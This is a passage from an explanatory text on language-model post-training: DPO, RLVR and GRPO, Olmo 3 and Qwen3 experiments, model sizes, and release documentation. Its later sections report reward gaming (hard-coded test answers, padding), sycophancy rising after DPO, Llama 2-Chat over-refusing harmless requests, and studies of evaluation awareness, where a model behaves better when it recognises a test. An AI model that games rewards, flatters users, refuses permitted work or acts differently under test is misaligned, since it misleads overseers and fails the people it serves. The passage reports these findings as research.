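R(y) = log p(y | x; θ) − log p(y | x; θ₀)

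This log-ratio is positive if the answer has become more probable since DPO began. The loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(β [R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At the start both log-ratios are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training R(y⁺) = 2 and R(y⁻) = −3. The preferred answer is now about seven times as probable as it was, and the rejected answer about one twentieth as probable. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5 and σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the loss falls to 0.47.

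The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.47, although both answers have become less probable. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the model has become more likely to write the good answer.

The constant β controls how far the model moves from the reference. With a larger β, a small change in probability produces a large margin. Once the margin is large, the pair has little further effect, because the size of the update is proportional to 1 − σ(margin).

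Olmo 3 uses a length-normalized version of the loss, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its answer, with β = 5. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so in the standard version, tiny changes to each token's probability can add up to a large value for a long answer. If the answers in the example have 100 and 150 tokens, the normalized margin is 5 × (2/100 + 3/150) = 0.2 and the loss is 0.60. Because of the division, Olmo 3's β of 5 is not comparable with a β of 0.1 in the standard loss.

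DPO makes small adjustments. For the 7B Think model, the learning rate was about 600 times lower than in SFT.

### Strong and weak answers

The scores on individual tests show more about the Olmo 3 team's experiment with Qwen3's answers, in which imitating them made a development model worse and DPO made it better:

| 7B Think, development version | Average of ten tests | Maths (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
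|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 70.3 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT, on Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO, Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 72.9 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further imitation lowered all ten scores, even though Qwen3 32B itself averages 83.2 on these tests. The team's explanation is that the model had already learned from better answers, but they didn't test this. A sudden change of style might also lower the scores. In a blog post, *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models*, Lambert, who helped develop Olmo 3, describes the team's intuition that a model trained with DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, not from the quality of the preferred one alone.

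DPO lowered three of the ten scores, and instruction following fell the most. This fits the intuition that DPO helps less where the two Qwen models' scores are closer, since they are closest on that test, at 87.4 and 62.3. By contrast, they score 80.3 and 11.2 on AIME 2024, a maths competition.

If only the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matters, even the preferred answers can come from a weak model. A lecture on this method, RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, describes a recipe for tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter model writes the preferred answers, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model writes the rejected ones. Nobody has to judge the answers, because the recipe assumes that the 3-billion-parameter model's answer is better.

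For Instruct, the team compared this approach with the older one, in which several models answer each prompt and a GPT model judges the answers:

| Source of preference pairs (7B Instruct, development version) | Average of nine tests | MATH | IFEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 47.7 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 55.6 |
| Newer answering models and judge | 55.4 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 51.2 |
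| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 50.4 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst answer | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| Large Qwen over small Qwen | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 49.5 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen pairs together | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 66.9 |

Using better models and a better judge brought no improvement over OLMo 2's data until the team deliberately made the rejected answers worse. The two kinds of pair also seem to complement each other, since the combination has the maths score of one and the instruction-following score of the other. But 1.9 of the 2.8 points by which the combination beats the Qwen pairs alone come from a single test, BIG-Bench Hard, which is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

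### RLVR: rewarding answers that pass a check

In RLVR, the model writes several answers to each prompt (eight for Olmo 3), and software gives each answer a reward. A maths answer gets 1 if it is algebraically equal to the reference answer and 0 if not. An answer to a prompt with several precise instructions gets 1 only if it follows all of them. For general chat, a judge model gives a score between 0 and 1.

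The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the average of its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r₈)

If three of the eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.375. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each wrong answer has an advantage of 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in a correct solution also becomes more likely. Over many prompts, these effects should mostly cancel out.

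If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Olmo 3's software discards these groups and tries more prompts until the batch is full.

To stop a single batch from changing the model too much, training maximizes this quantity, averaged over tokens:

min(qA, clip(q, 0.8, 1.272) A)

Here q is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clip keeps q between the two limits. The formula stops raising the probability of a token in a right answer once the token has become 27.2% more probable, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a wrong answer once it has become 20% less probable.

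This is a modified form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. Ettinger and colleagues changed several parts of it:

- **No division by the standard deviation.** The original divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That multiplies the advantages by about 3 when one answer in eight is right but only by 2 when four are, so very hard and very easy prompts get extra weight.
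- **Averaging over all tokens.** The original averages within each answer first. A token in a long wrong answer then gets a smaller penalty than one in a short wrong answer, which can encourage rambling.
- **No penalty for moving away from the starting model.** Many recipes subtract one. The team found that training stayed stable without it.
- **A correction for mismatched software.** The program that generates answers and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. The team multiplies the objective by the ratio of the two, with a cap of 2. They used this for the 32B Think model but not for the 7B one, so the two sizes had slightly different training objectives.

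RLVR can also start directly from the base model. Ai2 released a set of models trained this way, called RL-Zero, so that researchers can study the effect of reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. These models did much better with a plain prompt than with a chat template, since the base model had seen almost no special formatting. Ai2 also removed RL prompts that overlapped with the earlier training data, because contamination can make even a meaningless reward appear to work.

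### What each stage adds

Ettinger and colleagues compared four versions of the 7B Think model, using 1,000 steps of RLVR where it was included:

| Stages | Average of ten tests | Maths (AIME 2025) | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

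DPO alone adds 2.6 points and RLVR alone adds 1.8. Together they add 4.0, so they mostly improve different things. DPO makes the model worse at following instructions, but RLVR more than makes up for this.

The team scored each version only once. Based on how much scores varied when they repeated a test, the standard deviation of a ten-test average should be about 0.2 points, so the differences between these averages are not just scoring noise. But repeating the training could also change the results, and this experiment cannot show by how much. Individual scores are less certain. The paper states that the model without DPO is never ahead after RLVR, but it is slightly ahead on IFEval and on a logic test, by margins small enough to be chance.

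One reason to do DPO before RLVR is that RLVR can reinforce a right answer only if the model sometimes writes one. On AIME problems, DPO raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, for every k up to 32. That should leave fewer groups in which all the answers are wrong.

The published scores for the 32B Instruct model show larger changes, and not all of them are improvements:

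| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Harder maths (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| New kinds of instruction (IFBench) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Maths scores improve at both stages. The 12-point rise on MATH is hard to attribute to style, although Lambert describes preference training as mostly changing style, with a smaller gain in ability. Some of the rise may come from length, because DPO tends to make answers longer and maths scores improve when the model writes out more steps.

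The chat score is the percentage of prompts on which a judge model picks the tested model's answer over a fixed rival's, corrected for length. It rose by 27.5 points with DPO and then fell by 9.9 with RLVR. The 7B Instruct model also lost 2.4 points in the last stage. The 32B Think model lost 4.4 points, then another 5.1 when Ai2 extended its RLVR, returning it to its SFT score of 69.1. The 7B Think model gained 1.5 points, so the score often falls in this stage but not always. A judge model's choices are only a rough guide to what human users want.

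The safety results are less consistent. In the 32B Instruct model, the safety score fell with DPO and barely recovered. In the 7B Instruct model, it held steady with DPO and fell by 2.3 points with RLVR. Extending RLVR for the 32B Think model raised its safety score from 68.8 to 83.6, although none of the RLVR datasets was specifically about safety. Developers therefore need to repeat safety tests after every stage, since later training may lower a good score from SFT.

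Publishing the intermediate checkpoints gives users a choice. Someone who cares more about chat than competition maths may prefer the 32B Instruct model as it was after DPO.

### Llama 2-Chat and Tülu 3

In 2023 Meta relied on people for much of what software now does. For Llama 2-Chat, annotators wrote answers for SFT and then compared pairs of answers from the model. Meta used the comparisons to train reward models, which take a prompt and an answer and return a score r. The basic loss for a reward model is

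L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If a reward model scores the preferred response 1.5 and the rejected one 1.0, the margin is 0.5 and the loss, −log σ(margin), is 0.47. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same form of loss but replaces each score with β times the log-ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model, so it needs no reward model.

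Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since the most helpful reply to a dangerous request may be the least safe. For rejection sampling, Meta had the chat model write several answers, then trained it on the one with the highest reward-model score. For reinforcement learning, it used the score as the reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

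Annotators then compared answers from the improved model, and Meta repeated the process for several rounds. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, so it needs fresh comparisons as the chat model improves and its answers change. Olmo 3's DPO has no such loop, because other models wrote all the pairs in advance. Meta's method can correct the model's current mistakes, but it requires many human judgments in every round. Outsiders also can't repeat it, because Meta didn't publish the comparisons.

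Ai2's Tülu 3 (2024) replaced most of this human work and published the results. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and introduced the sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR that Olmo 3 later followed. Its preference pairs came from a pool of models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Tülu 3 scored higher than Meta's own chat versions of the same base models, so the difference must come from post-training. The team kept some benchmarks aside until development was over to guard against tuning for particular tests. They also described methods that didn't reliably help, which companies seldom do.

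Tülu 3 still depended on base models with undisclosed training data. Olmo 3 used base models with disclosed training data and extended reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to code and general chat.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot report in 2026

The leading developers of weights-only models now train specialist models and then combine them. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain with SFT and GRPO, and then merged their skills into one model by on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes, reports that there were more than ten specialists and that the model also learned to judge answers during training, which reduced the need for human annotation.

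Similarly, *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on the model from which Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, describes reinforcement learning on general, coding and agentic tasks (in which the model takes many actions with tools) at several levels of reasoning effort. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of effort, and distilled them into a single model. Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated virtual machines for the model to work in during training and evaluation.

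In ordinary distillation, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote, as in Olmo 3's SFT. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. A common loss at each position is

KL = Σ p_student(v) log(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the two models agree and large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely. The student thus gets corrections on the mistakes it actually makes. It also gets a signal at every token, whereas RLVR provides one reward for a whole answer. With several teachers, the developer can use the coding teacher for coding prompts and so on, which avoids having to balance every skill in one long run of reinforcement learning.

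These descriptions are enough for other developers to try the same methods, but not to reproduce the models. The model card for NVIDIA's hosted version of *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists the collection and labelling of the training data as undisclosed. Outsiders can't work out which prompts or rewards caused a particular behaviour, or run comparisons like Ai2's between DPO and RLVR.

### How tuning goes wrong

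More preference training with DPO is not always better. In Olmo 3's trials, scores for chat and logic puzzles levelled off or fell after about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME scores were still rising. This doesn't show up in the training loss, so the team tuned the number of pairs and chose the best version by benchmark scores.

When the Olmo 3 team ran reinforcement learning only on precise instructions, the chat score fell as the IFEval score rose. With a mixture of domains, IFEval reached a similar level and the chat score stayed high. Single-domain runs also earned higher training rewards than the mixed run but did no better on the tests. Developers can detect this problem by tracking skills that are not part of the training. IFEval is a poor check on its own because Olmo 3's training prompts use the same types of instruction. IFBench tests other types, so the 32B Think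 model's 20-point gain on it during extended RLVR is better evidence that the skill carries over to them.

Larger models write longer answers, and judge models tend to score them higher. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered preference pairs, the preferred answer was more than 500 tokens longer, enough to teach the model to favour longer answers. Dividing by length in the DPO loss doesn't remove this pattern from the data, so for chat and multi-turn prompts the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Maths scores fell at first, but the less verbose 7B model did better after RLVR. The team suggests that it made better use of its 8,000-token limit per answer. The simplest way to notice verbosity is to record the average answer length at each stage and compare it with the scores.

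When a preference pair combines responses from a large and a small model, the responses differ in more than quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B goes along with users to please them. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced more of this behaviour than training on the judged pairs alone. The same contrast that improves maths can therefore teach an unwanted behaviour even when the prompts are unrelated to it. Filtering by topic won't find the problem, so developers have to test for the behaviour before and after DPO.

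Llama 2-Chat became known for refusing harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a process on a computer. Such a model scores well on a test that contains only harmful requests. Developers need to add harmless requests with similar wording to the test and count refusals of those as errors.

**Gaming the reward.** A program that recognizes the test inputs and prints stored answers can pass a coding check without solving the problem. Padding can meet a minimum word count. Nonsense is less likely to earn a high score from a judge model, but judge models have biases, including one toward longer answers. The usual sign of gaming is a reward that keeps rising while scores on separate tests stay flat, and reading a sample of highly rewarded answers often shows the cause. Ettinger and colleagues think that mixing domains reduced gaming in Olmo 3, because the mixed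 run had lower rewards but equally good test results.

Some failures don't affect benchmark scores. The team trained Instruct models with different limits on answer length during RLVR and found little difference in the scores. But when they chatted with the models in an internal demo, the 7B model with the longer limit and the 32B model with the shorter one behaved badly enough that the team chose the opposite setting for each.

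## Choosing sizes and variants

Most developers release a chat model as a family. They offer several sizes because users have different hardware, and several tunings because a model trained to reason at length is slow to answer a simple question. Alibaba's Qwen3 has eight sizes, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The members of a family usually differ in more than size, but researchers often treat them as one model scaled up or down and report that some behaviour grows with size.

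### Memory and speed

A parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision and half a byte at 4-bit precision. Qwen3-32B therefore needs 32 × 2 = 64 GB for its parameters at 16 bits and 32 × 0.5 = 16 GB at 4 bits. Real 4-bit files are slightly larger, about 18 GB in this case, because they also store a scale for each small group of parameters.

The conversation takes up memory too. In every layer, the model stores keys and values for each token so far, which later tokens look up. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so at two bytes per number a token takes

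2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes.

A conversation of 32,768 tokens takes 8.6 GB of memory. Together with the 4-bit parameters, that makes 26.6 GB. This is too much for a consumer graphics card with 24 GB, although a short conversation would fit.

In a dense model, every parameter works on every token. In each layer of Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models, a small router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token:

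| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 470 GB | 118 GB |

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, needs almost as much memory as the dense Qwen3-32B but does about a tenth of the computation per token. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports that Qwen3's mixture-of-experts base models perform about as well as dense ones with five times as many active parameters. Such a model suits a company that serves many users and has enough memory but wants to reduce computation. It helps less if memory is the limit.

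A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, its total parameter count and the number of parameters it uses for each token. A graph of behaviour against size can look different depending on which one the researcher plots. Fully open families such as Olmo may soon have this problem too. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes Ai2's new software for training mixture-of-experts models as a core system behind the next generation of Olmo.

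### Reasoning and direct answers

Reasoning variants do better on hard problems. Olmo 3's 32B Think model scores 78.1 on the AIME 2025 maths competition, compared with 57.9 for the 32B Instruct model. On the easier MATH problems, the gap is only 2.8 points. But reasoning variants take longer to answer. Ettinger and colleagues report that answers averaged 14,628 tokens during reinforcement learning, which would take about 12 minutes at 20 tokens per second.

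Ai2 released Think and Instruct as separate models, whereas each original Qwen3 chat model can either reason before answering or answer directly. The Qwen3 models reason by default. As *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains, the chat template can turn this off by starting the assistant's turn with an empty reasoning block, which the model has learned to follow with a direct answer.

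The reasoning switch in Qwen3's chat models can make an experiment's results hard to interpret. If a researcher trains one of these models on a teacher's answers with reasoning turned off and its score rises, the model may have learned from the teacher, or it may have started reasoning again despite the empty thinking block. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by training Qwen3's base models instead. That isn't possible at every size, because Alibaba did not release the base model of Qwen3-32B.

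Tuning can matter more than size. Alibaba later retuned the 4B model to answer only directly and called it Instruct-2507. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives these scores, all without the reasoning mode:

| Test | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B Instruct-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (AIME 2025) | 19.1 | 20.9 | 47.4 |
| Science (GPQA) | 41.7 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Chat (Arena-Hard v2) | 9.5 | 15.5 | 43.4 |
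| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.4 |

Doubling the size added 1.8 points in maths, and retuning added 28.3. A paper that identifies its model only as "Qwen3 4B" leaves out which tuned variant it used, which is more important than the parameter count.

### One family, several recipes

Ai2 trained the two sizes of Olmo 3 slightly differently. It pretrained the 32B model on 5.5 trillion tokens and the 7B on 5.9 trillion. The 32B also had twice as much long-context training, and Ai2 averaged the parameters of two midtraining runs to make it.

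The reinforcement learning differed more. The team filtered the prompts to suit the 7B Think model, then reused them for the 32B model because they lacked the computing power and time to build a new set. More of those prompts would be too easy for a stronger model, which may have limited the 32B model's improvement. However, the 32B model also had three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, which helped it. The gap between the two models therefore reflects these differences in training as well as size.

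Not every training difference between sizes affects performance much. The team first trained the 7B Think model without the software-mismatch correction they used for the 32B model. When they repeated the run on their newer software, it took 6 days instead of 15, and the model performed about as well.

Qwen3's post-training method depends on model size. Alibaba put the 32B and 235B models through four stages: SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on maths and code, SFT to add direct answers, and general reinforcement learning. It made the other six chat models by distilling the larger ones, first off-policy and then on-policy. The Qwen Team found that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for small models and took much less compute.

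That is a good reason to distil, but distillation makes the sizes harder to compare. It can create a jump between sizes, since a difference between the 14B and 32B models may come from the training method instead of the size. It can also hide a trend, since the 4B and 14B models may behave alike because both picked up the behaviour from a teacher. Small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models have the same problem, according to PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a summary of an Ai2 technical report.

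Models of similar size from different families can differ even more. The computation needed to train a dense model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Olmo 3 7B on 6 trillion, so Qwen3 8B took nearly seven times as much computation to train. The Qwen3 8B base model averages 67.2 on a set of maths tests, compared with 54.6 for Olmo 3 7B and 18.3 for xLSTM 7B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

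This matters for claims that larger models in general will show more of some behaviour. Someone deciding which model to install can ignore it, because they only need to know how the finished models behave. The evidence for a general claim about size is much better if the trend appears within several families and doesn't coincide with a change of recipe.

### Pythia and Olmicro

EleutherAI built Pythia for this kind of comparison. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained base models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model and trained a second set of eight on a deduplicated copy of the data. They also kept the design consistent across sizes, even where they expected this to hurt the smaller models.

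One Pythia experiment tested whether models do better on questions whose terms appear often in the training data. After 65,000 steps, a little under halfway through training, a correlation appeared in the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters but was largely absent from the smaller ones. All the models had been trained on the same text by then, so different data cannot explain the result.

Even in Pythia, though, researchers have to decide what to hold constant. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is 26 tokens per parameter for the largest model and about 16,000 for the smallest. (These figures leave out the embeddings, the tables that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out when comparing sizes, because they make up almost three quarters of the 70M model.)

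Pythia is also weak by current standards. Its 12B model does no better than chance on the MMLU knowledge test. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, excluded the Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed poorly, and added newer OLMo models.

Ai2's Olmicro is a modern replacement for Pythia's smaller models, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across its five sizes. Ai2 increased the pretraining data with model size, to 2,000 tokens per parameter (again without embeddings), and then gave every model the same 200 billion tokens of midtraining and long-context training. PyTorchKR lists the token counts and Ai2's estimates of training time on a machine with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs:

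| Model | Pretraining tokens | All tokens | Share from the later stages | Days on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | 423 billion | 623 billion | 32% | 1 |
| 450M | 754 billion | 954 billion | 21% | 2.8 |
| 810M | 1.42 trillion | 1.62 trillion | 12% | 8.8 |
| 1.4B | 2.59 trillion | 2.79 trillion | 7% | 28 |
| 2.7B | 5.07 trillion | 5.27 trillion | 4% | 103 |

The models share a training recipe, but the proportions of its stages differ. The later stages, which use curated data, make up a third of the smallest model's training and very little of the largest's. A difference between the finished models could come from their size, the amount of training text or this change in the data mixture.

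The checkpoints help separate these. A researcher can compare the 2.7B model after 423 billion tokens with the 275M model at the end of pretraining. The comparison isn't perfect, because by then Ai2 had lowered the small model's learning rate to zero, which usually improves scores, but had not yet done so for the large model. Since each stage of Olmicro starts from the weights alone, the researcher can also run midtraining from both checkpoints and compare the results.

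Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that a trend line fitted to the four smaller models predicts the 2.7B model's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. This suggests that small experiments can help predict the performance of slightly larger models. But the prediction covers only a doubling of size, and an average can rise smoothly even when scores on individual skills do not.

Ai2 released Olmicro only as base models, so researchers who want to study chat behaviour would first have to give each size the same post-training themselves.

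### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than afterwards. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that it follows a power law in model size (awareness = a × sizeᵇ, where a and b are constants). If so, researchers could forecast evaluation awareness in models that don't exist yet.

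They measured it with a linear probe. They ran 203 examples contrasting tests with ordinary use through each model and recorded the activations in every layer. The difference between the average activations for tests and for ordinary use gives a direction, v. They then measured how far the activations for each of 400 other prompts, labelled as tests or ordinary use, pointed along v.

The result is an AUROC, the chance that a random prompt of one kind scores higher than a random prompt of the other. A value of 0.5 means the probe cannot separate the two kinds, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. For each model, the team plotted how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5, and found that this distance grew with model size.

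The evidence for a law is thin. The paper counts 15 models from four families but names only ten of them: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and GPT-OSS-20B. The other five are presumably Qwen 2.5 models, which the main analysis excludes. Only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and its largest model departs from the family's trend. The only model above 27 billion parameters is Llama 3.1 70B, so the top of the curve depends on one family. The paper draws a smoothed line but gives no values for a and b.

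The team excluded Qwen because of an unusual pattern and earlier reports that its training data contained test questions. But Qwen's awareness also did not rise with model size, and excluding a family that doesn't fit the trend makes the agreement among the others less convincing. The choice of chat template also made a substantial difference for GPT-OSS-20B. Picking the best layer favours larger models because they have more layers to pick from (80 in Llama 3.1 70B, 32 in the 8B model).

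Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used nearly the same probe on more sizes per family, and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test:

| Model | Probe (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
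| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 51.5% |

With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC is at most about 0.03, so some of the variation in Qwen could be chance. The fall in Gemma 2 is too large to be chance. One of the smallest models has the highest AUROC. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test prompts and found no sign of it in any family, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

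These results don't show that awareness falls with size either. Google distilled the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models from a larger model but not the 27B, so the training method changes along with the size. Manek also tested different generations of Gemma and Llama from those used for the original claim. In addition, a probe can detect information in the activations that the model doesn't use. Together, the two studies show that awareness depends heavily on model family, but they give no sound basis for predicting it from size.

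### What people download

The average size of models downloaded from Hugging Face rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few very large models raise the average, but most downloads are still of models too small to be good chat models.

Small models also lead in downloads partly because developers release so many of them. Hugging Face reports that, among the ten most popular models in each size class, the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters gets about four times as many downloads as the median model with more than 100 billion, though automated downloads inflate this difference too.

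Many people run a modified or redistributed copy of a model instead of the original developer's files. Unaffiliated developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, and much of their work is compressing, adapting and redistributing other people's models. Qwen alone has more than 113,000 derived models.

Compression to 4 bits rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels. If the levels in a group are 0.01 apart, a parameter of 0.0234 becomes 0.02. These small errors slightly change the probability of every possible next token. The most probable token usually stays the same, but when two are nearly tied, the compressed model may pick the other one, and the rest of the answer then differs too. A compressed copy can therefore match the original's average score and still answer particular prompts differently, which is one reason published scores can be hard to reproduce. People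 also compress models in different ways, such as by keeping some layers at higher precision, so two 4-bit copies of the same model may not behave identically.

Merging combines the parameters of two models, most simply as a weighted average, θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂. It generally works only if both come from the same base model. Ai2 merges models from different runs of the same recipe and tests the result before release. Hobbyists often merge models with quite different tuning, such as a standard chat model and one trained not to refuse requests. The merged model may refuse some requests and not others, and neither parent's safety results apply to it. Ancestry tests can sometimes identify the parents, but someone has to rerun the parents' tests on the merged model to find out how it behaves.

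## Documenting a release

Users depend on the developer's documentation to find out how a model was trained and tuned. Few developers document as much as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. Many open-weight models come with only a web page, a table of scores and a report that covers the training data in a few paragraphs.

### What each document is for

| Document | Who needs it | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
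| Model card | Someone deciding whether to use the model | Base model, size, languages, licence, chat template, intended uses, known weaknesses, scores with test settings |
| Technical report | Someone who wants to understand or repeat the training | Architecture, every training stage and its settings, computing power, the experiments behind each choice, failed attempts |
| Data documentation | Someone checking for bias, test questions or their own work | Sources, dates, licences, filters, and the final mixture with its repeats |
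| Training logs | Someone whose own run gives different results | Loss and learning rate at each step, restarts, the exact configuration and software versions |
| Safety report | Someone deciding whether to release or deploy the model | Risks considered, test prompts and scoring, which checkpoint the developer tested, outside testers, the effect of each safeguard |
| Change record | Someone comparing results from different dates | Dated changes to the weights, template, licence and documents |

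Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. They wanted developers to report scores separately for different groups of people and conditions of use, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. For a chat model, that means reporting separate scores for at least each language the developer advertises.

Readers can use training logs to answer questions that a report leaves open. Ai2's logs, for example, showed how OLMo 2's SFT run combined token losses. Training software writes these files anyway, so publishing them takes little extra work.

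A safety report for an open-weight model has to cover more than a report for a hosted model. A company that hosts a model can keep its own filters in place, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. The report should therefore include tests of the model after this kind of training.

Developers often neglect to record what has changed in a release. A corrected chat template can change a model's answers even though the weights stay the same, and a retuned model may keep most of its old name, as Qwen3 4B did. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, recommend that each release also list which parts of the earlier documentation still apply, which have changed and where the evidence is. Without such a list, a reader who finds no description of data filtering in a new report can't tell whether the developer kept the old method or dropped it.

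### A checklist for pretraining

Islam and Zaman's study also provides a ready-made checklist. They took 24 items about pretraining from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring system that researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, and checked the documentation of 41 base-model releases from 17 families. Of these, 27 are open-weight releases with little else, and 14 also give substantial access to training data and code, which makes them fully open or close to it. The table shows how many releases in each group met each requirement:

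| Item to document | Open-weight (of 27) | Fully open (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| All training stages | 27 | 14 |
| What each stage trains the model to do | 23 | 14 |
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| Why the developer processed the data | 14 | 14 |
| All processing methods | 10 | 14 |
| How each method works | 6 | 14 |
| Type and number of chips | 9 | 10 |
| Who supplied the computing power | 6 | 11 |
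| Models that this one derives from, and how | 8 | 9 |
| Ways of acquiring data (crawling, licensing and so on) | 5 | 14 |
| Data from users of the developer's products | 2 | 14 |
| How those users learn of this | 1 | 14 |
| Licensed data sources | 1 | 13 |
| Payment for licensed data | 1 | 13 |
| Five largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Share of each language, and how the developer identified it | 2 | 0 |
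| Training time, in days and in chip-hours | 1 | 1 |
| Total computation, and how the developer measured it | 0 | 2 |
| Share of each subject or type of site | 0 | 3 |
| Crawler's name and how sites can opt out | 0 | 1 |
| Where to get all the obtainable data | 0 | 14 |
| Code to train and run the model | 0 | 14 |
| A named outside party with access to the data | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and every benchmark used | 0 | 0 |

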